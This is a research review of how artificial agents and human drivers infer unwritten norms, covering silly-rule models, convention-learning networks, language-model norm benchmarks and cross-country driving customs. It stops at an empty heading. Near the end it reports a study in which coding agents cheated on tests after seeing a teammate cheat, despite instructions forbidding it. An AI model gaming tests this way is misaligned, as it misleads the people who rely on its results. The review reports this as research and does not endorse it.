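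Suppose 60% of members are punishers. A member who is unsure of this starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, which is also an estimate of 60%. If the next bystander is a non-punisher, which happens 40% of the time, the estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the group no longer seems worth staying in. If nine silly interactions accompany each important one, the member sees ten bystanders while taking the same risk as before. The estimate then falls below 50% only about 17% of the time.

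The researchers used these starting beliefs to simulate 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. When punishers lost little by punishing and nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, making leaving the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. If members were already confident about enforcement, however, silly rules only made them worse off.

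In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found that silly rules also give agents practice at enforcing rules. Groups of eight agents collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had poisoned it.

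In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could then punish it. A punished agent lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if its target had broken a taboo, but lost 20 if not. An agent therefore profited from punishing only if at least 58% of its targets were offenders, and it had to learn to recognise, approach and hit them. A third set of groups had the same taboo and a second one against eating a harmless berry.

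Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with one taboo first became good at punishing and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berry. Groups with two taboos ate less poison throughout training. They also kept punishing accurately once they had learned how, whereas some groups with one taboo went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. But the second taboo led to more punishment, and it clearly raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training.

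*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), a later article by the same researchers, explains why a second taboo can help agents learn the first. Enforcement takes much the same skill whatever the norm, so agents that practice on a silly rule get better at enforcing an important one. Agents have to learn compliance separately for each norm, because they must learn which berry to avoid, and they can do so only once others punish violations reliably.

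These experiments show how a group can learn to enforce norms, but not how a newcomer joins a group that already enforces them. The environment marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so no agent had to infer the norm. A newcomer might still benefit from silly rules in the way the 2018 model describes, because a group with many rules gives the newcomer more chances to see how strictly it enforces them.

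Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also argue that an artificial newcomer should distinguish silly rules from important ones. It should expect silly rules to vary more from place to place, and give priority to important rules when following all of them would be too burdensome. They ask, but don't answer, whether a highway full of automated cars that ignored silly rules would leave human drivers less sure that others still enforce the important ones.

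### Separating the task from the convention

A driver who moves abroad doesn't have to learn again how to match speeds or judge a gap. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, designed a neural network to keep these two kinds of knowledge apart. One module learns the task, and a separate module for each partner learns that partner's conventions. The probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with partner *i* is:

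πᵢ(*a* | *s*) = *g*(*a* | *s*) × *g*ᵢ(*a* | *z*) / *Z*

Here *g* is the task module's distribution over actions, and *g*ᵢ is the partner module's. The task module also passes a summary of the situation, *z*, to the partner module. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Many combinations of the two modules would produce the same behaviour, so the researchers added a penalty to make each learn its own part. For *n* training partners, the penalty is:

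*D*(*s*) = Σₐ |*g*(*a* | *s*) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ πᵢ(*a* | *s*)|

This pushes the task module towards the agent's average behaviour across all its partners. Suppose there are four actions, and half the partners prefer the first while half prefer the third. The task module gives each of those two a probability of 50% and rules out the others. If one partner's module then gives the third action nine times the weight of the first, the agent chooses the third 90% of the time. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps the task module and resets the partner module. It then only has to learn which of the two actions this partner prefers. Where all partners respond the same way, the task module already determines which action to take.

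Shih and colleagues tested the network in a game of choosing matching options, a block-placing puzzle and a small version of the card game Hanabi. It generally adapted to new partners better than a single network trained with all the training partners, separate modules without the penalty, and a network trained by a standard method for fast adaptation. In the first two games, it also handled a changed task with a familiar partner better than the modules without the penalty.

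In an experiment with 23 pairs, people also carried conventions from one task to another. The partners, in separate rooms, tried to choose the same option. After five tries on one task, each pair moved to another. Pairs matched more often on the first try when the new task offered the same two good options as before than when it offered two different ones.

The method assumes that the agent knows which partner it is facing and that new partners resemble the training partners. If every training partner kept right, the average would include keeping right, so the task module would learn it as part of driving. A car trained only in the United States would then have to unlearn this in the United Kingdom.

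The underlying theory also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about their choices in others. This rules out generalisation, such as a newcomer applying a lesson from one slip road to the next.

### Adapting without retraining

The 2021 network still had to train a new module for each partner. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adapts without further training. CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, uses the same kind of neural network as language models. Its input includes a record of its last five rounds with a partner, and it adjusts its behaviour to that record much as a language model adjusts its answers to examples in a prompt.

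To train CooT, the researchers created partners with hidden preferences, such as one that disliked picking up dishes. They then trained a specialist agent for each partner to work with it as well as possible. CooT learned from the records of 36 specialists to predict what the specialist for a given partner would do next. When CooT meets an unfamiliar partner, it starts with an empty record.

The main tests used the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. CooT played 50 rounds in a row with each of 10 unfamiliar artificial partners, or 15 in the kitchen with several recipes. The table compares its average score with that of the best of seven other methods in each kitchen.

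| Kitchen | CooT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129 | 134 |
| Bothway Coordination | 102 | 99 |
| Coordination Ring | 38 | 41 |
| Counter Circuit | 28 | 22 |
| Coordination Ring with several recipes | 46 | 30 |

CooT had little or no advantage in the first two kitchens, where the cooks can work largely on their own. Its lead was clearest when the cooks had to coordinate closely on several recipes. Averaged over all five kitchens, it scored 57% of what a specialist would have with the same partner, compared with 44% for the next-best method.

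CooT also did well with people. In a study with 36 participants, it averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53 for the best of three other agents, and half the participants chose it as their favourite partner. But the participants rated it only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up (3.1 against 2.9).

With unfamiliar artificial partners, CooT improved over roughly the first 15 rounds and then held steady. When the researchers suddenly replaced one partner with another that had different preferences, CooT took one to six rounds to recover. It performed worse when given more than five rounds of history, probably because the older rounds no longer reflected its partner's current behavior. A newcomer deciding how quickly to discount old evidence faces the same trade-off.

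CooT learns from reactions in the broad sense, because its record includes how partners responded to its moves. However, its training does not encourage it to probe, since it learns to copy specialists that already suit their partners and have nothing to find out. CooT also assumes that its partners share its goal and differ mainly in their habits. It has no separate estimate of what the wider group does. After a change of partner, it treats the old partner's last few rounds as evidence about the new one until those rounds drop out of the record.

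### Following or leading

Partners may also be able to adapt, and may know more than one convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of two strangers who each speak several languages and try a few to find the best one they share. An agent trained only with partners that never adapt has no reason to try alternatives, so it follows whichever convention its partner uses first, even if the partner would have switched to a better one.

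ConventionPlay trains an agent in three stages. The first uses self-play to produce agents that each stick to one convention. The second trains followers that can adapt to only a limited set of those conventions. In the third, the final agent trains with both kinds of partner. It does best if it finds out what each partner can do, leads those that can switch to a better convention and follows the rest.

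Sriraman and colleagues tested it in two games, one where players repeatedly tried to choose the same option and another where they tried to meet at the same landmark. The table shows the results when some options were worth more than others. Each figure is the share of the best possible reward with that partner, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Matching, fixed partners | Matching, adaptive partners | Landmarks, fixed partners | Landmarks, adaptive partners |
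|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only with fixed partners | 48% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| The same, but partners sometimes act at random | 47% | 64% | 94% | 74% |
| SyKLRBR, an earlier layered method | 42% | 59% | 94% | 81% |
| ConventionPlay | 60% | 75% | 96% | 89% |

In the landmark game, the agent headed for the most valuable landmark first. If its partner showed no sign of adapting, the agent went to the partner's landmark instead. If the partner could adapt, the agent kept trying valuable landmarks until the partner switched. When all options were worth the same, leading had little benefit, and ConventionPlay did about as well as the best of the other methods.

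A ConventionPlay agent did less well in the matching game with unequal options when paired with a copy of itself. These pairs achieved 60% of the best possible reward, compared with 71% to 92% for pairs trained by the other methods. Perhaps both agents kept trying to lead, though the researchers don't examine why. In the landmark game, pairs of ConventionPlay agents did slightly better than the other pairs.

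ConventionPlay assumes that a partner's set of conventions is fixed, that both players receive the same reward, and that the agent deals with one partner at a time. These assumptions fit two people choosing a language better than a newcomer merging from a slip road. A driver already on the main road who could follow either merging convention still has good reason to keep to the one that the drivers behind expect.

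## How well language-model agents infer unwritten norms

Language models can adapt to a group without the special training described above, but they are hard to test because they have already learned many norms from their training text. A model that queues in a simulated café may have learned to do so from books rather than from the other customers. Two studies from late 2026 avoid this problem by using unfamiliar silly rules.

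### A hidden norm in a simulated café

*NormGym*, from November 2026, puts a newcomer in a public space such as a café or a post office, laid out as a grid. Six to ten agents share the space, and each wears orange, green or blue to show its social group. At each step, an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has to reach a place, such as a counter or a seat, and then leave, and it earns 10 points for each. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm, so a single violation cancels all the points it can earn from the task.

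An agent can break the norm, but when it does, a red cross appears beside it for one step, visible to all the agents. Every agent except the newcomer is scripted. Most of them follow the norm, but one always takes the shortest route, even when that breaks the norm, so the newcomer can see violations as well as compliance.

The 50 norms fall into four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
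|---|---|---|
| Access: where agents may go | 12 | No one may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure: how or when an agent may act | 11 | No one may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination: how agents queue | 16 | The queue runs two steps left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation: who gets a shared resource | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right |

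The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the model controlling it sees an image of the room and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. The researchers tell the model that a norm may apply and ask it to infer the norm. They then run six tests in which the model can consult its last guess but can't revise it. The tests use new starting positions and goals, and three take place in the café and three in a building the newcomer has never seen.

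The café has three exits, and agents can use any of them to complete the task. Nine of the 50 norms are about exits. Three require everyone to use one particular door, three forbid one door, and three assign a door to each colour of agent. Suppose the norm in force forbids the bottom door, and an orange agent gets a red cross for leaving through it. Five of the nine norms would explain the cross: the ban on the bottom door, the rule that everyone must use the left door, the rule that everyone must use the right door, and the two colour schemes that send orange agents to one of those doors. If a second orange agent leaves by the left door without a cross, that rules out the two norms that require orange agents to use the right door. If a third leaves by the right door without a cross, only the ban on the bottom door remains.

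The newcomer can therefore identify this norm without breaking it. It needs three observations, and two of them are of other agents complying. But the models don't get the list of possible norms, so they also have to think of the right candidates.

In the tests, the researchers arrange the goals so that the most direct route breaks the norm. For this norm, they tell the newcomer to sit at the bottom right, where the nearest exit is the bottom door. Their main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to complete both goals within 100 steps without any violations. A program that ignores norms and takes the shortest path always fails, and so does an agent that avoids violations by staying in a corner.

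### Scores

The table shows joint success for the three strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The first five columns of figures are for the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
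| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm** | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| **Best person on each of 25 norms** | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

The models had little trouble with the task itself. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in writing, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. The rise was largest for queues, from about 21% to 92%. Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 4%.

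The ranking of the top two models is less certain than it looks in the table. Each model went through only one learning phase per norm. A single bad guess could therefore spoil all the tests for that norm, so the 11-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the café could partly be luck.

The models' performance fell fairly little in an unseen building, probably because they carried over a rule in words, such as a ban on the bottom door, which makes as much sense in a post office as in a café. Conventional reinforcement learning agents transferred much less well. The researchers trained separate agents for each norm, for a million steps each, and the better of two designs achieved 12.7% joint success in the café but only 2.0% elsewhere.

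Those agents also show what can happen when a learner treats sanctions only as penalties to avoid. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed almost every task in the café, usually by breaking the norm. With the penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the café tests they only waited. They seem to have learned that moving could be penalized, but not which moves were wrong.

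The human score of 88% can't be used to judge whether an average person does better than Claude Opus 5, because it counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The researchers wanted only to check that people could solve the tests. If each person had a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one person in a group of four would master it about 88% of the time.

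### Little learning from other agents

To see where the learning went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written guess by how closely it matched the true norm. Thirty people who checked a sample agreed with about 70% of the scores and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off well short of perfect. The models were still getting evidence after that, because they kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses.

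The newcomer's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this guess from step 40 to step 96, although other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a cross. It changed its guess only when one of its own moves received a cross.

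Every violation in this café draws a cross, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the guess. Even in a group that punished only 5% of violations, 173 unpunished moves would cut the odds that such a norm existed by a factor of about 7,000. Most human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

The test's design may partly explain why the models learned less from other agents' violations than from their own. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, a newcomer that breaks the norm gets a written note about it, and its memory keeps up to five of its own older violations. Another agent's violation appears only as a cross in that step's image, and is missing from the record of the last ten steps unless the model mentions the cross in its reasoning. The design doesn't as easily explain why the models learned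 almost nothing from compliance, because the record lists where every agent stood.

A driver who learned only from their own violations would have to cut people off to find out what annoys them.

The models also inferred norms that did not exist. When the researchers split each final guess into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were invented, and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, Claude Opus 5 correctly described how the queue formed, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and about a third of them were at least partly correct. Invented rules barely reduce joint success, because a newcomer can avoid a few squares unnecessarily and still finish in time. Claude Opus 5 could therefore achieve the highest score despite inventing many rules. Similarly, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's apple-watching learner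 found most of the real norms along with many false ones.

### Training on some norms and testing on others

The researchers then tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and held back 17 from the same four families. They compared four kinds of exercise, each of which gave the model a history of events in the café so far. The table shows how well the model did on new examples of each exercise and in the full café test with the 17 held-back norms.

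| Exercise | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Joint success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 17% | 47% | 3.9% |
| Choose a move that complies | 26% | 56% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53% | 80% | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge them | 40% | 70% | 13.7% |

The model learned every exercise, but little of what it learned carried over to the café. The best result was 7 successes in 51 tests (13.7%). Even after training, the model's guesses barely changed when it saw other agents comply or receive crosses.

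The comparison between exercises is not quite fair because three of the four trained versions started with extra practice on successful runs by other language models, and the version that only judged moves did not. Some of the gain from the combined exercise may have come from that extra practice. Larger models might benefit more from the same training.

### A debate group that refuses to answer

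*Reading the Room*, from October 2026, tests the same ability in conversation. Three agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning. Two of them follow a hidden norm, such as including a star symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs or replacing the word "and" with the made-up word "drendal". If the third agent, a newcomer, follows the norm in its latest message, the others share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

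The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, worked through 50 questions with three rounds of discussion each. At first it only observed the others' discussions, then it gradually took part more often. The others' reasoning improved its answers, which gave it an incentive to learn the norm.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions to help it. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, lower than when the others always shared their reasoning. The newcomer still rarely followed the norm when Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, replaced the small one.

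The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a language model rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble past conversations, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to follow it.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.
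- Contrastive compares the other agents' messages with newcomer messages that drew a refusal.

These modules made the newcomer follow norms much more often, but the results depended heavily on which model they used. Averaged over the designs, messages followed the norm about 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit did best overall, at 61%, although it never states a rule. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B, probably because a wrong description of the norm makes every later message wrong too.

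The modules gave the newcomer hints about the norm as well as a way to process its memories. Without a module, the newcomer had only an instruction to find constructive ways of restarting the discussion if others would not engage. Three of the modules include a statement that the group has a hidden norm, and Direct Edit contains an instruction to match the group's way of writing. So the experiment can't show whether the newcomer needed a special mechanism or just a hint that there was something to look for.

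Messages followed the norm about 61% of the time when it required only a small insertion, such as a symbol or an emoji, but only 17% of the time when it required a word to appear an exact number of times. This gap has little to do with inference, since counting words while writing is hard even for a model that knows the rule. Other differences are harder to explain. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit opened messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the norm required that word instead. A module that understood that messages had to open with a particular word should have managed both.

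### Copying habits along with norms

In a further experiment, the established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, such as repeating a certain word or adding stars. A newcomer with normative competence would adopt the norm and ignore the habits. The modules over-imitated by copying the habits too, and in many cases they copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The modules that followed the norm most often also tended to copy the most habits.

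In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were to use a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed all four. Its output also included invented purposes for them, such as lightning bolts to mark paragraphs and stars for minor points in lists. In another case, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module left this out and inferred that "velmish" was compulsory.

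Over-imitation is unsurprising for Direct Edit, which is told to make messages consistent with the group's past conversations. Infer + Edit is also given only examples of the established agents' behaviour. The other two designs, which compare those agents with the newcomer, copied habits somewhat less. This suggests that information about refusals reduces over-imitation but isn't enough to prevent it.

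Children over-imitate too. A child may copy an adult who taps a box before opening it, even though the tap does nothing. Psychologists disagree about why. One explanation is that the child thinks the tap is needed to open the box. Kenward and colleagues argued in 2010 that the behaviour is better seen as norm learning, with the child concluding that one is supposed to tap first. On that view, over-imitation is a sensible response to not knowing which actions matter. Children are also selective. *Reading the Room* cites a 2016 experiment in which Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers considered the downsides of unnecessary actions when deciding whether to copy them.

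The researchers tested whether language models also become more selective when adopting habits has a downside. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for almost every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, which had followed norms best, both fell by more than half.

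The researchers conclude that the models kept copying and ran out of room for the answer and the norm. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the habits and how much room copying them took. So it doesn't show whether a model copies the same habit less when copying takes more room, which is the comparison needed to judge models against children.

### Can models tell a norm from a habit?

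*NormGym* reports a more encouraging result from a similar test. It took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every step or all leaving by the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol still achieved 100% joint success on six of the eight norms.

The choice of norms favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already followed all eight perfectly, so it presumably understood them well, and its score could only stay the same or fall. The debate experiments included many norms that the modules had never mastered. GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than the three models in the debate modules, and neither study ran the same models in both settings.

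The studies also measured different things. In the debate, researchers counted how often the newcomer copied a habit, while in the café, they counted tasks completed without violations, and a newcomer that paused after every step could still get a perfect score. The café researchers also read the model's guesses and found that it never mistook the habit for the norm. But it did worse on the two norms that forbade using a door. In one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' pauses and missed the ban on the door.

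The sanctions are clearer in the café than in the debate. In the café, a cross appears immediately after a particular move, so a newcomer that keeps walking without a pause soon finds that the others don't object. In the debate, "No response." applies to a whole message and doesn't show what was wrong with it. A newcomer that copies everything will get answers, but won't learn which part of its message led to them.

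The newcomer could identify the norm by testing variations of an accepted message. Suppose the message contains a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish", and exactly one of them is the norm. The newcomer can leave out two of the four and see whether the other agents still answer. Either result leaves two candidates, and a second message that includes only one of them shows which is the norm. The study fixed in advance when the newcomer would watch and when it would take part, and the modules' instructions did not suggest such tests.

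In the debate, each habit belonged to only one of the two established agents, so a newcomer could have ruled it out as a norm by comparing them. Newcomers in the café test couldn't do this because all the scripted agents shared the habit. Vague sanctions therefore can't fully explain the over-imitation in the debate.

The two results are compatible if strong models can follow an enforced norm while also believing in several others that don't exist. Claude Opus 5's long lists of invented rules also suggest this. The fault would be hard to see in the café, where extra rules usually do little harm, but the 200-word limit exposed it.

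### Group chats, silence and newer models

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models on more natural norms in simulated group chats. In one chat, friends respond to bad exam results with dark jokes and react badly to a sympathetic message. The model receives no hint that a norm exists. Each model took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down in 84% of the chats where others sanctioned it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 80%, and four open-weight models did so in 58% to 72%. These figures count apologies even when the model later repeated the mistake. Models responded to direct criticism more often than to mockery (80% against 61%). None of the models had a normative module, but their training had probably included similar norms, and the group's displeasure was much easier to interpret than "No response."

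The chats also qualify *NormGym*'s finding about other agents' compliance. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often others had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it, the less often the model broke it afterwards. The correlations were modest (−0.33 and −0.24), and the four open-weight models showed none. The two stronger models probably learned something from watching. Differences in how easy the norms are could also produce this pattern, since a model may break an easier norm later, after seeing more demonstrations, and repeat the mistake less. But the weaker models should then have shown the same pattern.

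Across the six models, compliance with the group's norm averaged 99% in groups that used first names and other informal address, but only 64% in groups that expected formal address. Jacniacki and Bilski attribute such gaps to the models' default style overriding the local norm.

A learner also needs to know how often people object to violations, because that determines how much it can infer from silence. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how others would react to everyday violations, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, and put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. People expected strangers to do nothing about 60% of the time. The models generally predicted more sanctions than people did.

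A model that expects too many sanctions would be too quick to conclude from silence that a behavior is allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake in the café, where it gave silence almost no weight. Rai and colleagues measured only what models predict, so a model could both expect too many sanctions and fail to notice when none came.

The models in *NormGym* already have successors, which may do better. The nearest evidence is from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which studied teams of coding agents whose instructions forbade a way of cheating on tests. In one experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, although a reviewer had rejected nearly all of those cheats. This fits the finding that models learn little from sanctions on others. Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to the best model in *NormGym*, never cheated, even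 when the team's records showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But its instructions stated the rule, so it only had to resist a bad example, whereas a newcomer in the café also has to discover the rule.

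## Unwritten rules in real traffic, and how people and automated cars pick them up

The researchers who built the café and the debate group invented the norms themselves, so they knew the right answers. Because no one has a list of the informal rules on real roads, researchers have to infer them from road users' reports and camera footage. The clearest cases are those where people regularly deviate from the law.

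### Where practice departs from the law

In Sweden, drivers must give way to traffic from the right at junctions where neither road has priority. Researchers asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield in ten imaginary encounters at such junctions. Their answers depended on the direction of the other car, as the law would suggest, but also on the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour. One group of drivers said they always yielded, another said they rarely did, a third mostly followed the legal rule, and a fourth gave different answers for different junctions. A newcomer who had learned only the legal rule would often wrongly predict what drivers in the other three groups would do.

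Norwegian cyclists and drivers have settled on a practice that contradicts the law. According to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Giving way when you cycle*, cyclists may ride across a pedestrian crossing but must then yield to cars, while cars must yield to cyclists who walk across. *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic* (Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues, 2023) reports that cyclists normally ride across and drivers let them.

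Game theory can explain this. The table uses the payoffs from the merging game and lists the cyclist's payoff first. Walking takes longer than riding, so both parties gain a little less when the cyclist walks.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist rides across** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Cyclist walks across** | 1.5, 0.5 | −10, −10 |
| **Cyclist gives way** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The law provides for two outcomes. In one, the cyclist walks across and the driver yields, but a cyclist who can count on the driver to yield does better by riding. In the other, the cyclist gives way and the driver goes. Neither would gain by changing only their own choice, but this outcome depends on the cyclist believing that the driver would go even if the cyclist rode out. Once a cyclist has visibly started to ride across, a driver who has time to stop does far better by stopping, so a cyclist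 who foresees this will ride. Researchers who watched three Norwegian crossings found that behaviour matched this prediction better than it matched the law.

As in the merging game, the cyclist does better by going first than by giving way only if the probability that the driver will yield is more than 11/13, or about 85%. The practice therefore works only where the great majority of drivers know it. A visiting driver who knew Norwegian law but not this practice would expect the cyclist to wait.

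Some drivers may stop for cyclists because they think the law requires it. Norwegian researchers who interviewed about 600 road users found that many didn't know that cyclists must yield when crossing a road from a cycle path. Science Norway reports that researchers see an advantage in such uncertainty, because it may lead people to communicate more. A newcomer can't tell from a single yield whether the driver is following a custom or has misunderstood the law. The difference could matter later, because a campaign to explain the law might change the behaviour of only those drivers who had misunderstood it.

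A gap between law and practice doesn't always mean that people share an informal rule. Transport Scotland found that drivers gave priority to people walking across side roads in fewer than half of the encounters it observed. If drivers yield about half the time, pedestrians can't rely on them either to stop or to keep going. The gap may also exist because people are slow to learn about a new law. In *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026), participants who were shown pictures of junctions were more likely to say they would yield if they knew that the priority rule had changed. A marked crossing also made that answer more likely, so road design can convey a rule to people who haven't heard of it.

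Some informal rules apply only in one city, or even at one junction. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, mention the "Pittsburgh left", in which oncoming drivers let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead of them when the light turns green. Smith, Thome and colleagues, in *An invariant may drive the decision to encroach at unsignalized intersections*, measured how much room drivers left when turning at junctions without signals. The distances differed between junctions but were nearly the same across situations at each one, where the researchers had expected wide variation. They suggest that drivers may rely on tacit knowledge of each junction. If so, a newcomer who has learned how much room to leave at one junction may still misjudge the next. However, the differences could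 also come from the junctions' layouts, without any shared rule.

Drivers enforce some of these rules themselves. *Sharing social space with strangers* describes ten focus groups in which drivers discussed when they expect courtesy, the wave that acknowledges it, and how they respond to people who break driving etiquette. The courtesy they expected depended on the situation, so a newcomer also has to learn when failing to wave would offend.

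### Merging in different countries

*Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues, 2024) compares how people merge in Germany and the UK. The researchers tested 27 drivers in a simulator in Leeds and compared them with 32 they had already tested in Germany. Each participant joined a motorway from a slip road, then drove past another slip road where a car was joining. In both situations, another car first matched the participant's speed and travelled alongside, then sped up to 130 km/h, slowed to 50 km/h or kept its speed. Each participant met every version twice, once with a turquoise light band that marked the other car as automated and once without.

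Unlike in most of Siebinga and colleagues' merging trials, neither car began with a clear advantage. The table shows what the participants did.

| Situation | German participants | UK participants |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, other car speeds up | Always merged behind it | A few merged ahead of it |
| Merging, other car slows down | Always merged ahead of it | A few merged behind it |
| Merging, other car keeps its speed | More often merged ahead of it | Merged behind it more often than Germans did |
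| On the motorway, merging car speeds up | Always let it in ahead | A few stayed ahead of it |
| On the motorway, merging car slows down | Always stayed ahead of it | About a third braked so hard that it went ahead |
| On the motorway, merging car keeps its speed | Most sped up to stay ahead | Let it in ahead more often than Germans did |

The last row comes closest to the choice between taking turns and keeping priority. Most German participants kept their place, while UK participants were more willing to give it up. All three collisions on this part of the UK route also happened when the merging car kept its speed. These 3 collisions in 54 encounters suggest that it is hard to coordinate with a driver who gives no sign of what they will do.

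The study can't show that different conventions caused these differences. Ehrhardt and colleagues used two different simulators and modelled the roads on those in each country. British slip roads usually have two lanes and are fairly straight, while German ones usually have one lane and are often curved. Some UK participants tried to force their way onto the motorway from the outer lane of the slip road, so they saw little of how the other car would have behaved. The speed limit was also about 113 km/h in the UK version, so a car accelerating to 130 km/h was speeding there but not in Germany. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately.

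Participants also rated how cooperative the other car had been. In both countries, drivers on the motorway thought a merging car was most cooperative when it slowed down and pulled in behind them. But in a questionnaire afterwards, UK participants most often said they would like a merging car to speed up. The researchers concluded that people often need to experience a situation before they can judge it, which is another reason for newcomers to be careful about relying on what locals say. Dong and colleagues repeat only the questionnaire answers in their survey of driving cues, which makes the two countries look further apart than the ratings do.

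Ehrhardt and colleagues think the differences are small enough for automated cars to cross the border without changing how they drive. But they chose two countries with similar cultures, so their result may not apply to countries that differ more. According to Dong and colleagues, drivers on main roads in China commonly slow down to let others merge even when they have right of way, while drivers in North America rarely do. This is almost exactly the contrast in the merging game, but the survey gives no measured rates of yielding.

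### How quickly a driver could adapt

Dong and colleagues note that such differences matter for training immigrants who already hold a driving licence. But their survey compares countries, and Ehrhardt and colleagues tested each group on its own country's roads. Neither study followed drivers who had moved, so we can learn from them what a newcomer might have to learn but not how long it would take.

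In theory, a driver could learn the local rule quickly. Suppose a driver arrives 90% sure that people take turns. As before, through drivers yield with probability 0.8 where people take turns and 0.3 where through traffic has priority. If two through drivers in a row refuse to yield, the odds that people take turns fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.7 to 1, so the driver should now think priority for through traffic more likely. A driver who arrives 99% sure would need to see four refusals in a row.

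Real drivers will probably take longer, since they may blame the first few refusals on rude individuals. They may also know the convention without being able to follow it quickly. To measure adaptation, researchers would need to record the same drivers at comparable junctions before and after a move, and check separately what the drivers expect others to do and what they do themselves.

### Automated cars that miss their turn

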